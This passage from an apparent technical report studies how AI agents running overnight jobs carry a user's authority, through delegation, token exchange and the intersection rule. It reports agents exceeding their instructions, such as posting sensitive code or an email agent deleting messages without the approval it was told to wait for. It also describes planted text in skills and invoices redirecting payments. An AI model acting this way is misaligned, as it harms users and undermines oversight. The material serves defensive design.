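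Both audits describe default behavior, before developers add any safeguards. A company that uses LangChain for payments can write its own check or rely on its payment service to enforce a limit, but nobody has counted how many do. The audits are therefore strong evidence about the defaults, but they can't show what share of jobs go wrong.

They also provide little information about time, which matters most for an overnight job. Santos-Grueiro studied it separately and found that LangChain's approval feature and the OpenHands agent software both run an approved call without rereading the approval policy. OpenAI's Agents SDK does look up a decision when the call runs, and ties it to the exact call and its details.

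A study by Zhou and colleagues, cited by Dantuluri and Sundi, found that more than 40% of 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet offered tools without any authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one. These conditions favor confused-deputy failures, because a server that doesn't identify its callers can't check their rights. But the study counted exposed servers, and an exposed server may never receive a harmful request.

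*Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) is the audit whose conditions most resemble an overnight run. It tested 11 agents in permissive settings with no human interaction, using skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code. The researchers identified 1,566 routes by which text in a skill might reach a sensitive operation. They confirmed that attacker-controlled content got through on 6.6% of them, or about 103, and in every one of those cases it caused the intended harm under the agent's authority. The 6.6% is a share of routes, and an attacker needs only one. A user who installs no malicious skills would not encounter this problem, but a single malicious skill could affect every job that loads it.

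### Agents that exceed their instructions

The figure most likely to be mistaken for a base rate is 19.2%, from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina. They started with 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and expanded these into 286 test tasks. Each task listed the user's request, what counted as completion, and one or more specific actions the user had not authorized.

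In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but it also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. The researchers allowed such actions in the test environment to see what agents would do when only the user's instructions restricted them.

Each task was run once in each of 24 configurations, which combined four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three agent programs. Agents took an unauthorized action in 1,315 of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across configurations, but was almost the same at low and high reasoning effort (19.3% and 19.1%). Among completed tasks it was 19.1%, so a company that checks only whether the work gets done would miss these failures.

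The user was available in every run. A language model played the user and was told not to monitor the agent but to answer whenever the agent contacted it. Each run was also limited to 35 turns and five minutes, far shorter than Dana's two-hour job. Zhang and colleagues note that the runs may miss failures that develop over days or through long chains of delegation.

The data do not provide a reliable failure rate for unattended jobs. Agents overstepped in 21.7% of the 4,616 runs in which they never contacted the user, compared with 13.9% of the runs in which they did. But the agents chose when to ask, and an agent that asks may be more careful in other ways too. Agents also often asked too late. In 214 of the 313 runs with both a question and an unauthorized action, every question came after the first such action. The comparison also does not measure what would happen if a careful agent asked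 a question while the user was away and got no reply.

The 19.2% also includes failures other than confused deputies. In the forum task, the agent overstepped on its own initiative, using access the user had given it, rather than at the request of someone who had no right to post. The tasks with malicious text come closest to a confused deputy. In 87 pairs of tasks that differed mainly in the source of pressure, agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with malicious text and 23.5% of runs with ordinary pressure, such as a vague request or a tempting item next to the one the user meant. This suggests that filtering out planted text would still leave a good deal of misuse in overnight jobs.

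The choice of tasks raises the figure, because every task contains something known to lead agents to overstep. Of the 286 tasks, 118 contain malicious material, whereas most of Dana's 400 invoices are presumably ordinary. The scoring lowers the figure, because the researchers counted only the unauthorized actions listed for each task. An agent that overstepped only in a way not on the list was scored as having done nothing wrong. There is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

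A smaller experiment is relevant to scheduled jobs because it repeated the same tasks. The researchers ran 30 tasks three times in each of the 24 configurations, for 720 combinations of task and agent. In 24.3% of these combinations, at least one of the three runs included an unauthorized action. If every run had an independent 19.2% chance of overstepping, the figure would be about 47%. The failures therefore seem to cluster, so some scheduled jobs might overstep nearly every time they run and others hardly ever, and an average over all jobs would describe neither kind well.

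Other tests give very different numbers. In a companion benchmark of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic presented a harmful request as a necessary step in the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorized action 60.3% of the time on average, and the 15 flagship models 18.9%. Individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. These attempts took place in a sandbox, and a payment service with proper checks would refuse some of them. Large overnight batches may well run on cheaper models, but Mellafe Zuvic infers this from prices and has no data on what companies use. For some models, rates are higher still in laboratory tests where an agent's approval disappears without warning, but these rates also depend on a change that the experimenters introduced every time.

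### Incidents

The largest incident people cite is the Salesloft Drift breach of August 2025. Drift is an AI chat agent for sales teams, and its customers connected it to services such as Salesforce, where companies keep customer records. Drift held OAuth tokens for those services so that it could work without a user present.

According to Salesloft's statement, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the attackers got into the company's GitHub account, which they used between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took its customers' tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported for Google's threat intelligence group, in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that the attackers used the tokens to take data from Salesforce customers from at least August 8 to August 18. Two days after the first report, Google extended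 its warning to all Drift customers, advising them to treat every token connected to the platform as potentially compromised.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organizations. In September, The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed an impact. Later accounts often omit the word "potentially". For example, Kolhe (2026) writes in *AI Security* that the attackers infiltrated over 700 organizations. The true number probably lies between 22 and Google's figure, since some affected companies will have said nothing in public.

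The attackers copied the tokens held by Drift's agent and presented them to Salesforce themselves. Because they made no request of the agent, this was not a confused-deputy failure. The remedy also differs, because a check on whether the original user still had access would have passed for every current employee. Tokens that worked only from Drift's own machines would have been much less useful to the attackers.

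Kolhe, who leads product strategy for AI agents at the identity company Okta, calls the breach a textbook case of credentials outliving their purpose. That description fits tokens whose owners had stopped using Drift, but customers who still used Drift every day, and had good reason to keep their tokens active, also lost data. The breach does show the risk of storing long-lived tokens for background work. If Dana's 90-day refresh token were stolen, the thief could use it long after the invoice job had finished.

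Clear public examples of an agent misusing the rights of a user who has logged off are hard to find. In one frequently retold case that comes close, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw in February 2026 to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to wait for her approval, but it began deleting them. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) quotes her posts about the incident, including "I couldn't stop it from my phone"; she had to run to the computer. The agent had valid access to the mailbox and no outsider had asked for the deletions, so the agent exceeded its instructions. Yue was also still in contact with it, whereas a user who was asleep would not have found out until morning.

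Researchers have also provoked failures in live agents. *aiAuthZ* (2026) summarizes *Agents of Chaos*, in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make autonomous agents with email, file access and lasting memory misbehave. The study describes 11 cases, including agents that obeyed people who did not own them, which is the original form of the confused-deputy problem. *aiAuthZ* classifies seven of the 11 as failures of identity or authorization. That is a share of the cases the researchers chose to write up, not of all the tasks the agents handled.

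Collecting more incidents would not show how often these failures occur. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) catalogs failures by type, but warns that its counts do not estimate how common each type is. Cases enter such a catalog because somebody noticed them and made them public. People might never notice a payment that Dana had no right to make if it went to a real supplier for a real invoice. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of 73 experienced users, found that users often forgot failures until the researchers described specific scenarios, and that neither their unprompted memories nor reports on Reddit gave a reliable estimate of how common failures are.

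### Surveys of companies

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, October 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent said their AI now decides and acts in cases that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. When asked about visibility in general, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

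About a quarter said that an agent had started an action nobody had approved. This is the survey's most relevant result, but it doesn't show how often such actions occur. It counts organizations that had at least one in a year, so a company with one unapproved action in a million counts the same as a company with thousands. The answer also depends on someone having noticed the action, which is less likely in the half of organizations that cannot audit everything.

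A summary attached to the article describes the 70% figure as the share of organizations that let agents act without human sign-off. The longer wording is about what has changed in a year, and a respondent could truthfully agree with it after automating one minor decision. The figure also does not show whether the person who set the task was present, or whether the company replaced human approval with an automatic check.

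Zorz introduces the figures without naming a sponsor. The expert who comments on them is a vice-president at Illumio, a security company, and recommends controls that limit what an agent can reach. That is no reason to dismiss the answers, but companies that sell security products benefit from questions that produce large numbers, as broad questions reliably do. Three in four organizations in this survey had met at least one "AI-related security issue or warning sign" in the past year, and *aiAuthZ* cites another 2026 survey in which 88% had a confirmed or suspected agent security incident. "Warning sign" and "suspected" could each cover a wide range of events.

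### What a real rate would count

A usable rate needs a defined group of systems and a fixed period. Let A be the set of all actions, such as payments or changes to files, that background jobs completed in that period after their users' sessions had ended. Let W be the actions in A that used excess, stale or misdirected authority, or that the approval did not cover. The rate is then

|W| / |A|.

To isolate confused deputies, W would include only actions requested by someone who had no right to cause them. Actions that a service refused belong in a separate count, because they show that a control worked.

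The number of failures can vary greatly depending on whether actions or jobs are counted. Suppose 380 of Dana's 400 invoices are under $500 and the worker pays those 380 after she has lost her rights. That adds 380 to a count of actions but only one to a count of jobs. A company would want the count of actions, or better still the total amount paid, to estimate its losses, and the count of jobs to decide how many jobs to review.

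For stale authority, the failure rate is more informative when measured only across jobs in which the user loses a necessary right before the work is done. If this happens in 50 of 10,000 overnight jobs, and 40 of those 50 continue anyway, the failure rate would be 0.4% across all jobs but 80% across the jobs in which the permission check mattered. The lower rate would mostly reflect how rarely people change roles overnight, and would hide the fact that the check usually fails when it is needed.

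The numerator is harder to collect. A payment service that checks the wrong party's rights will record the payment as a success, so nobody can identify the failures from its logs alone. Someone has to compare each action, or a random sample, with separate records of what the user was allowed to do at that moment, where the instruction came from and what the approval covered. Only about half of the organizations in the October survey said they could list every action. A failure rate based on that half might be too low for the rest if companies that keep complete records also tend to control their agents more carefully.

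## Choosing whose authority the job runs under

Nobody yet knows how often a job like Dana's goes wrong, but its designer still has to decide whose authority the worker will use at 02:00. The worker can use a service account shared with many other jobs. It can impersonate Dana, so that its requests to the payment service identify only her. It can act under delegation, so that its requests identify both Dana and the agent. Or the company can give the agent its own identity and rights.

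The decision limits every later check, because a payment service can test the rights only of parties it can identify.

| Identity | The payment service sees | The log records | If Dana changes role or leaves | Justified for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | The account | The same account for every user's job | The job continues | Low-risk work that is the same for every user |
| Impersonation | Dana | Dana, as if she had paid the invoice herself | The job stops only if something checks her current status and rights | Simple operations on services that cannot recognize an agent |
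| Delegation | Dana and the agent | Both | The service can refuse, if it checks her current rights | Work that depends on one person's rights |
| The agent's own identity | The agent | The agent, whose owner appears in a separate register | The job continues until somebody withdraws the agent's rights | Work the organization wants done whoever starts it |

### Shared accounts and impersonation

A shared service account is convenient for overnight jobs because an employee's departure doesn't interrupt them. But in addition to the excess authority described earlier, it leaves a poor record. If ten people's jobs pay invoices through one service account, an investigator has to use the worker's own files to work out whose job made each payment.

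In *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project with contributors from Google, IBM and Amazon, gives the example of an invoice agent with broad rights and a shared account. Planted text makes the agent alter supplier records and start fraudulent payments. The coalition accepts narrowly limited service accounts for low-risk tasks such as answering questions from public information. It tells companies to eliminate shared accounts as a first step, but allows a crew of cooperating agents to share one.

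Impersonation ties the job to Dana's rights, but it hides the agent's role because, as South points out, services often log an agent's request exactly as they would log the user's own. If a payment goes wrong at 03:00, Dana can't use the payment log to show that she didn't make it.

*Introduction to tasks*, Snowflake's documentation for scheduled jobs in its cloud database, contains an example of how misleading such a log can be. Jane gives Billy a role that is allowed to impersonate her. Billy then changes a scheduled task to run as Jane, and the history attributes every later run to Jane. Billy's name appears in the records of the role grant and the edit, but not in the records of the runs. Snowflake supports this arrangement for testing and advises against it in production.

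The same page warns that impersonation gives a task all of the user's privileges, including any the user gains after the task is created. If Dana had been promoted at 18:30 instead of losing her payment rights, an old job that impersonated her could have made larger payments than she could authorize when she set it up.

Sometimes a designer has to let the agent act as the user. An agent that operates a website through a browser, for example, uses the same pages and login as the user, and the site usually can't tell them apart. Where there is a choice, the Coalition for Secure AI prefers delegation for anything beyond simple, tool-like operations.

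### Delegation and the agent's own identity

Under delegation, the worker's credential names both Dana and the agent. The payment service can set a lower limit for the agent than for Dana, or block the agent without blocking her. If a payment is disputed, the log shows that the agent made it for Dana. But the credential doesn't prove that Dana still has the right to pay, so the service also has to look up her current role.

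The argument for giving the agent its own identity is strongest for long tasks. South describes an agent that sets up a new employee over days or weeks, ordering hardware, creating accounts and enrolling the person in benefits. Credentials tied to a user's session expire long before this work ends, so South recommends giving the agent a durable identity, separate from the user's. A durable identity is also worth stealing, because a thief could use it in several company systems for weeks. South therefore wants companies to be able to remove the identity from every connected system, since canceling one token would leave the others in place.

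Giving an agent its own identity differs from using a shared service account only if the company keeps that identity's scope narrow. The Coalition recommends a separate identity for each running instance of an agent, and a register that lists its owner. If a company uses one "finance agent" identity for every finance job, that identity is a shared service account.

Giving the agent its own identity also does not let a service identify who is behind the request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* examined the cloud identity systems that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer for agents. These systems let the receiving service recognize the agent, but they do not show what the human sponsor allowed.

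Designers can combine the two approaches. In the Coalition's main example, an invoice agent logs in as itself and also presents a token from the accounts employee it is working for, and the services check both.

### The intersection rule

Once a service can see both parties, it can apply the intersection rule: the job may do only what the user, the agent and the task all permit. Write A for the agent and T for the set of privileges that the task needs. At time t, the job may use

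Priv(U, t) ∩ Priv(A, t) ∩ T.

A sample policy from the Coalition for Secure AI lets an agent make a payment only if the agent has the invoice-agent role, the user is an accounts-payable analyst, the amount is no more than 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list and a risk score is below 70.

Suppose the company uses the permissions below for Dana's job. The agent may make payments over $500 because it also works for managers, and Dana keeps her other rights after 18:30.

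| Permission | Dana at 17:00 | Dana at 02:00 | Agent | Task | Job at 17:00 | Job at 02:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| invoices.read | yes | yes | yes | yes | **yes** | **yes** |
| invoices.match | yes | yes | yes | yes | **yes** | **yes** |
| payments.create, under $500 | yes | no | yes | yes | **yes** | **no** |
| payments.create, over $500 | no | no | yes | no | **no** | **no** |
| suppliers.edit | yes | yes | no | no | **no** | **no** |
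| email.send | yes | yes | yes | no | **no** | **no** |

At 02:00 the worker can still match all 400 invoices but can't pay any of them. It can leave the matched invoices for somebody who has payment rights, so most of the night's work is still useful. The last row shows why the task needs its own column. Dana and the agent are both allowed to send email, so only the task's limits would stop planted text from getting the company's records mailed to a stranger.

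The task column is also the hardest to fill in, because Dana typed a sentence, not a list of permissions. *Authorization Architectures* proposes an "authorization envelope" that records the operations, objects, recipients and time window a task allows, and how far the agent may delegate it. Ordinary OAuth scopes are too coarse for this, because a scope such as *files.read* doesn't specify which files the task needs or who may receive their contents.

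South suggests that AI could translate a user's instruction into formal rules for the system to enforce. But a model can get the translation wrong, and an attacker may try to influence it. For Dana's job, the safest time to write the rules is 17:00, before the agent reads any invoices. If a model wrote them at 02:00 with the invoices in its context, the text in invoice 212 could affect what the job was allowed to do.

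The rules also need to be specific. Suppose Dana had kept her payment rights and the task column allowed any payment under $500. The fraudulent $460 payment in the earlier example would pass all three tests. It would fail if the task allowed payments only for matched invoices and only to bank accounts already on file.

The rule would be too strict if it applied to everything the worker does. For example, the worker has to write to its own activity log, which Dana has no right to change. The Coalition therefore separates an agent's own rights from those it uses on someone's behalf, much as Tymshare let its compiler "switch hats". This separation is safe only if ordinary program code classifies which actions are the worker's own housekeeping. If the model classifies them, planted text could cause it to treat a payment as housekeeping and skip the check on Dana's rights.

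Older payment services may accept only a simple key, so they cannot receive two identities. A gateway in front of such a service can apply the rule and then make the request with the key. The worker must have no other route to the service, or it could avoid the check.

### What older systems do when an account is disabled

Unix computers have for decades run jobs for absent users through cron, a program that starts commands at set times. Each user can keep a list of commands, called a crontab, which cron runs under that user's account. Tikhiy (2007), in *cvs commit*, changed the version in the FreeBSD operating system to check the account just before running each command and skip the command if the account is unavailable. The change was meant to stop users from setting up a "delayed backdoor" that would run when the administrator did not want them on the system.

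Tikhiy put the check at that point because an account can expire or be reactivated without a change to its crontab. One example was a system with paid access, where a customer's jobs stop when the subscription runs out and start again after the next payment.

Another developer worried that the change would break programs such as mailing-list software, which run scheduled jobs under accounts that nobody can log in to. Tikhiy replied that those jobs would continue. By default, cron skips a command if the account has expired, if an administrator has locked it, or if an administrator has temporarily disabled logins system-wide. An expired password doesn't stop the job. The check applies to users' personal crontabs but not to the system's own crontab, which administrators maintain, according to FreeBSD's manual page *CRON(8)*.

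Snowflake made nearly the opposite choice for database tasks. By default, a system service runs each task with the privileges of the role that owns it. A role is a named set of privileges that several people may hold. If an administrator deletes or locks the account of the person who wrote the task, or removes that person's roles, the task keeps running. Snowflake presents this as an advantage because it avoids complications when staff change.

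If someone deletes a task's owner role, ownership passes to the role they used to delete it, and Snowflake pauses the task until the new owner resumes it. A run already in progress finishes under the deleted role.

A task's author can instead have it run as a named user. This setting adds the privileges of the user's default secondary roles to those of the role that owns the task, rather than applying the intersection rule, so it can give the task more power. Snowflake recommends creating a dedicated service user for such tasks, partly because a task that runs as an employee may stop when the employee leaves.

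Kerberos, the login system used in many Windows networks, faces the same problem as a job scheduler when one service contacts another for a user. A central server issues tickets that prove the user's identity. Microsoft's *Protocol Overview* describes an older method in which a service could receive a user's forwarded master ticket and use it to obtain tickets for any other service in that user's name. The service's requests identified only the user, so an attacker who took over the service could impersonate the user across the network.

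Constrained delegation, which Microsoft introduced in Windows Server 2003, restricts which services a server may contact on a user's behalf, according to Microsoft's *Kerberos Constrained Delegation Overview*. It also improves the log, since the audit record includes both the user and the services the request passed through, according to Microsoft's *s4u delegation info and constrained delegation*.

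Kerberos can refuse a new ticket when the user's account is disabled, expired or locked. Microsoft's *Check Account Policy for Every Session Ticket Request* requires the refusal only if an administrator has turned on the setting for it and the master ticket has passed a certain age. The central server must also belong to the user's own domain, because servers elsewhere can't make the check. The check takes place when a service requests a ticket, so it doesn't affect tickets the service already holds.

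None of these account checks would stop Dana's job, because her account is still active even though she has changed role. Cron would start the command and Kerberos would issue the ticket. The outcome would then depend on whether the payment service looked up her current rights. A company that relies on disabling accounts will block jobs left by people who leave, but not those left by people who move to another department.

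### Should a job outlast its user?

People who design these systems disagree about whether a job should lose its authority when its user does. Tikhiy's backdoor is one reason it should. An employee who expects to be dismissed could schedule a job to copy customer files a week later, and if the job kept its authority, it would run after the company had locked the employee out. Another reason applies even when nobody has bad intentions. Dana lent the agent her right to pay, and she can't keep lending that right once the company has taken it back.

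Database administrators often see the opposite problem. Straight Path SQL, a consultancy, warns that jobs in Microsoft's SQL Server fail when a company disables the account of the employee who owns them, or when that account locks because its password has expired. It adds that anyone who breaks into an employee's account can alter the jobs it owns. The consultancy recommends using a service account that business users can't access.

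That arrangement needs maintenance too. Broadcom's support article *Error* describes scheduled jobs that failed after a customer replaced a service account, because SQL Server couldn't look up the old one. Someone had to reassign each failing job to the new account.

South leans toward organizational ownership and recommends that companies automate the transfer of agents between owners instead of tying an agent to one user's workflow. In the example of the new employee, the manager who started the process might resign in the second week, but the employee would still need a laptop and a benefits plan.

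Each position is reasonable for some jobs, depending on whose decision the job carries out. A job should stop with its user if it depends on that person's judgment or private access, as when it sorts a mailbox, searches personal files or makes payments the user chose. Payroll, backups and tax reports should continue, because the company has decided they must happen regardless of who set them up.

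If Dana asked for the job on her own initiative, it belongs with the first kind, and the payments should wait for someone who has the right to make them, unless the company has ruled that her earlier instructions stand. If the company pays small invoices every night as a matter of policy, the job should run under the agent's own identity, with the accounts department as its owner.

A personal job can become important to the company without anyone deciding it should. This may happen more often as scheduled agents become easier to create. Snowflake used to require an administrator to grant the privilege of creating or running scheduled agent tasks. It now gives every user that privilege by default, though administrators can revoke it.

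Snowflake's treatment of a deleted owner role suggests that a job whose owner changes should pause until the new owner accepts it. The new owner should have the authority to grant the rights the job needs, and should review those rights before the job resumes. Otherwise the department may inherit a job with every right its former owner ever had.

A job that runs under the organization's authority can still become a confused deputy if employees control its inputs. A nightly payment job can safely use rights that Dana lacks if it pays only invoices the company has already approved, just as Hardy's compiler could safely use its extra rights to write its own statistics. If Dana can add an invoice or change a payee, the job has to check whether she has the right to cause that payment.

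### Jobs with several users

Suppose the worker handles invoices for Dana and her colleague Luis in one run. Dana may make payments of up to $500 and Luis up to $2,000. If the worker combines their rights and one of Dana's invoices for $1,500 is put on the payment list by mistake, the worker will pay it under Luis's limit. If it allows only what both may do, it will refuse $1,500 payments that Luis may make. The worker should record who requested each invoice and apply the intersection rule to that person alone.

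Shared output needs a different rule. South gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a company chat channel. The agent can read salary data because the officer can, so it may reveal them to everyone in the channel. OAuth lets an application act for one user, and no widely used protocol limits the agent to what every member of the channel is allowed to see.

*When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) proposes finding the permissions all recipients share before the agent retrieves anything. The agent then never receives the salary file, so it can't leak it. Filtering the finished answer is less reliable because the filter has to recognize the sensitive parts.

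Kolhe supports the proposal with four serious flaws from 2025, in products from Anthropic, Microsoft, ServiceNow and Salesforce. In three of them, planted instructions sent data to an address an attacker controlled, and in the ServiceNow case the attacker impersonated another user. Comparing the permissions of a channel's members would not have stopped any of these attacks unless the system also treated the outside address as a recipient. The salary example supports the proposal better, since everyone in it is a legitimate user.

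The rule also has practical limits. In a channel with 200 members, the permissions they all share may cover almost nothing. An agent can also combine harmless sources to reach a sensitive conclusion. *Authorization Architectures* notes that calendars, locations and emails together may reveal a relationship that none of them reveals alone.

Overnight work adds a delay between retrieving the data and showing it to people. If the worker checks the channel's members at 02:00 and posts its report at 08:00, a contractor who joined at 07:00 can read the figures even though the worker never checked that contractor's access. Checking again at 08:00 would catch that contractor, but not one who joins at noon and scrolls back. For sensitive reports, the worker can post a link instead, and the service that stores the report can check each reader's rights when they open it.

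## Passing identity from the user to the worker

Suppose the company chooses delegation for Dana's job, so that every service can identify both Dana and the invoice agent. At 02:00 the worker has no login session to use, only what the application stored nine hours earlier. If the application stored too little, the worker will fall back on its own rights, but if it stored a working credential, anyone who finds that credential may be able to use it.

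### From the queue to the first tool call

A safer design stores Dana's permission in one place and queues only a reference to it:

1. At 17:00 the application shows Dana what the agent will be able to do overnight. She confirms, and the authorization server stores the grant.
2. The application puts a message on the queue with a reference to the grant, and signs the message.
3. At 02:00 the worker takes the message and authenticates to the authorization server with its own key, which the message does not contain.
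4. The server verifies the signature, finds the grant, and confirms that it is still in force and that this worker may carry it out. The server also looks up Dana's current rights.
5. The server issues an access token that identifies Dana and the agent, works at one service and expires within minutes.
6. The worker's program code attaches the token to the first tool call. The model that chose the call never receives the token.

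A designer has to combine several mechanisms to pass the user's identity to the worker. Dantuluri and Sundi compared nine standards and token formats against their list of eight protections, and none provided all eight.

Two shortcuts produce a bad queue message. One is to copy Dana's access token into it:

```json
{ "task": "match and pay invoices", "access_token": "eyJhbGciOi..." }
```

An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. Anyone who can read the queue, its backups or its error logs could pay invoices as Dana until 18:00. The token expires then, eight hours before the job starts, so the job fails. A developer who notices the failure might queue Dana's refresh token instead, which lasts 90 days.

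The other shortcut is to send only her user ID:

```json
{ "task": "match and pay invoices", "user_id": "dana" }
```

This message contains nothing worth stealing, but also no evidence that Dana asked for anything. The worker therefore has to act with its own rights, which leads to the excess authority described earlier.

A good message for the same job could look like this:

```json
{
  "task_id": "task-7731",
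  "user": "dana@example.com",
  "agent": "invoice-agent",
  "actions": ["invoices.read", "invoices.match", "payments.create"],
  "limits": {
    "invoices": "batch-1203",
    "payment_below_usd": 500,
    "payees": "on file at 17:00"
  },
  "expires": "2026-12-04T04:30:00Z",
  "grant": "grant-58c1",
  "signature": "..."
}
```

| Field | Why the message includes it |
|---|---|
| task_id | The server can recognize a message that the queue delivers twice, and an auditor can connect each payment to this job |
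| user | Services need to know whose rights to check |
| agent | Another agent that picks up the message by mistake cannot use the grant |
| actions | The worker cannot obtain a token for anything else, such as sending email |
| limits | A payment outside the 400 invoices, at $500 or above, or to a new bank account falls outside the grant |
| expires | A message that sits in a stalled queue until next week starts nothing |
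| grant | The server can find what Dana confirmed, and can see whether anyone has since changed or withdrawn it |
| signature | The server can detect any change to the other fields |

The server should follow the stored grant and treat the fields in the message as a copy. If a manager lowers the payment limit at 20:00, the stored grant is updated, but the message still contains the old limit. A message with only the task ID, the grant reference and a signature would be just as safe, but harder for an operator to read when something goes wrong.

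The signature does not stop anyone from copying the whole message, but a copy is of little use because the server issues tokens only to a worker that has authenticated with its own key.

### Exchanging one token for another

To issue the worker's token, the server can use token exchange, an extension of OAuth that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as RFC 8693 in 2020. The IETF publishes the OAuth standards. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, describe how a program presents one token to an authorization server and asks for a different one. The worker's request at 02:00 would include:

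- a subject token, which represents the party for whom the worker wants to act, here Dana;
- an actor token, which represents the party that will do the acting, here the invoice agent;
- an audience, which is the service where the worker will use the new token;
- a scope, which lists the permissions the worker wants there.

The actor token is optional, but without it the result can only be impersonation. Even with it, the server decides whether to issue a token that identifies both parties.

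The new token is often a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed piece of text made up of named statements called claims. Decoded, the worker's token might read:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://invoices.example.com",
  "sub": "dana@example.com",
  "scope": "invoices.read invoices.match",
  "exp": 1796350200,
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
}
```

Here *iss* is the server that issued the token, *aud* is the only service that should accept it, and *sub* is the person whose authority it carries. The token expires at 02:10 on 4 December, which *exp* gives in seconds since 1970. The *act* claim identifies the current actor, and without it this would be an impersonation token.

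The scope leaves out payments because Dana lost that right at 18:30. If she had kept it, the worker should have requested a separate token for the payment service, because under the standard, a request that lists several services and scopes counts as asking for every scope at every service.

If the worker hands the matching to a sub-agent, the server can issue a token whose *act* claim identifies the sub-agent, with the invoice agent nested inside it as an earlier actor. The nesting serves only as a history, because Jones and colleagues forbid services to base access decisions on earlier actors. A service that follows the standard therefore can't refuse a request because a distrusted agent handled it two steps before. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds that the standard sets no common rules for preserving or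 validating the chain. Another proposal, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), addresses the lack of a consistent way to identify the actor across different kinds of token.

A more basic problem for overnight work is that the server must reject an invalid subject token, and Dana's access token from 17:00 expired at 18:00. The worker has to present something else for her. It could use a fresh access token, which the system obtains with her refresh token, or the signed grant reference from the queue. The standard permits token types other than those it lists, so a company can define one for its grants, but the company has to write the rules for that type itself.

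A subject token can also include a *may_act* claim, which identifies a party that may act for the user. This claim helps with delayed work because it can identify the invoice agent at 17:00, before anyone knows which machine will run the job.

An exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If someone revokes Dana's token at 02:05, the worker's token still works until 02:10 unless the company has built its own way to pass on the revocation. With ten-minute tokens, a two-hour job needs at least 12 tokens for each service it uses throughout, and the server can refuse each request for a new one.

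### Keeping refresh tokens away from the worker

According to Jones and colleagues, a server typically does not return a refresh token from a token exchange, but it can do so when a program needs access after the user has left. They ask each deployment to document when programs should expect one. Support for long-running work on a user's behalf therefore depends on the platform, and a developer cannot assume that a server that exchanges tokens will also renew them while the user is away.

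Under the MCP standard, an agent authenticates to a tool server, which may then have to authenticate to another service such as Salesforce. South notes that the protocol has not fully standardized this second connection, so developers often write their own. Each custom connection is another place where someone may store a long-lived token.

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) collects evidence of credentials stored this way being stolen or exposed. In 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a software-building tool, took 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, in part by using the AI tools installed there to search for them. A survey of public code on GitHub found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them valid. These figures come from developers' machines and public files, and company servers may be better protected. But a worker that keeps Dana's refresh token in a file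 or an environment variable has the same weakness, because the model and every program it starts may be able to read the token.

Ganesan's remedy is to never let a credential that can produce further tokens reach the process that runs the model. For Dana's job, the refresh token would stay in an encrypted store that only the authorization server or a separate token service can read. The worker would request access tokens and receive nothing longer-lived. The token managers described earlier already keep refresh tokens away from the agent, but the agent's API key then becomes the secret to protect.

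If the application requested the refresh token only for this job, the token service should delete it when the grant expires at 04:30. The job doesn't need a refresh token if the server accepts the grant reference as a subject token.

### Transaction tokens

An access token for the payment service describes what the worker may do there, but usually not which payment the worker is making. Inside the company, that payment may pass through several programs, such as one that checks the budget and one that contacts the bank. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a token that carries the details of one transaction through all of these programs.

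A central service issues the token, which includes the user, the program that requested it, a unique transaction number and a set of details that stay fixed. In the draft's example, those details are an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares, and the token lasts six minutes. For Dana's job, they could be the invoice number, amount and bank account, so a later program could detect any change to the account number. But the central service may take these details from the worker's request. If planted text has already caused the worker to put a new account in that request, the token will carry that account unchanged to the bank.

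For scheduled work, the draft lets a worker with no incoming token sign its own statement naming the user, or send the name in an unsigned object, which again passes a bare user ID. The draft describes such a transaction as an impersonation of a user "chosen based on information accessible to the workload". The transaction's safety depends on the central service, which must authenticate the worker and decide whether it may act for that user. The draft leaves the policy for that decision to each company.

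One helpful rule in the draft requires the central service to reject a request if it cannot determine the subject token's scope from the token itself or another trusted source. A bare name has no scope, so the service would have to find Dana's limits somewhere else, and her stored grant is an obvious place. In effect, the draft requires a grant record for delayed work but does not define one.

A transaction token cannot wait in the queue either. Tulshibagwale and colleagues expect it to last minutes at most, even for batch work, and forbid the service from issuing refresh tokens with it or replacing it after it expires. Dana's worker handles an invoice every 18 seconds on average, so requesting a new transaction token for each payment would be reasonable. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) is a separate draft that no working group had adopted by May 2026.

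### Working across organizations

Suppose that a bank, rather than the company that runs the other services, runs the payment service and accepts only tokens from its own authorization server. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the worker can get such a token in two steps. The worker first uses token exchange at the company's authorization server to get a short-lived signed grant addressed to the bank. It then presents this grant to the bank's server, which validates it and issues an access token for the payment service. An IETF write-up reports many implementations, including one in Keycloak, an open-source login server.

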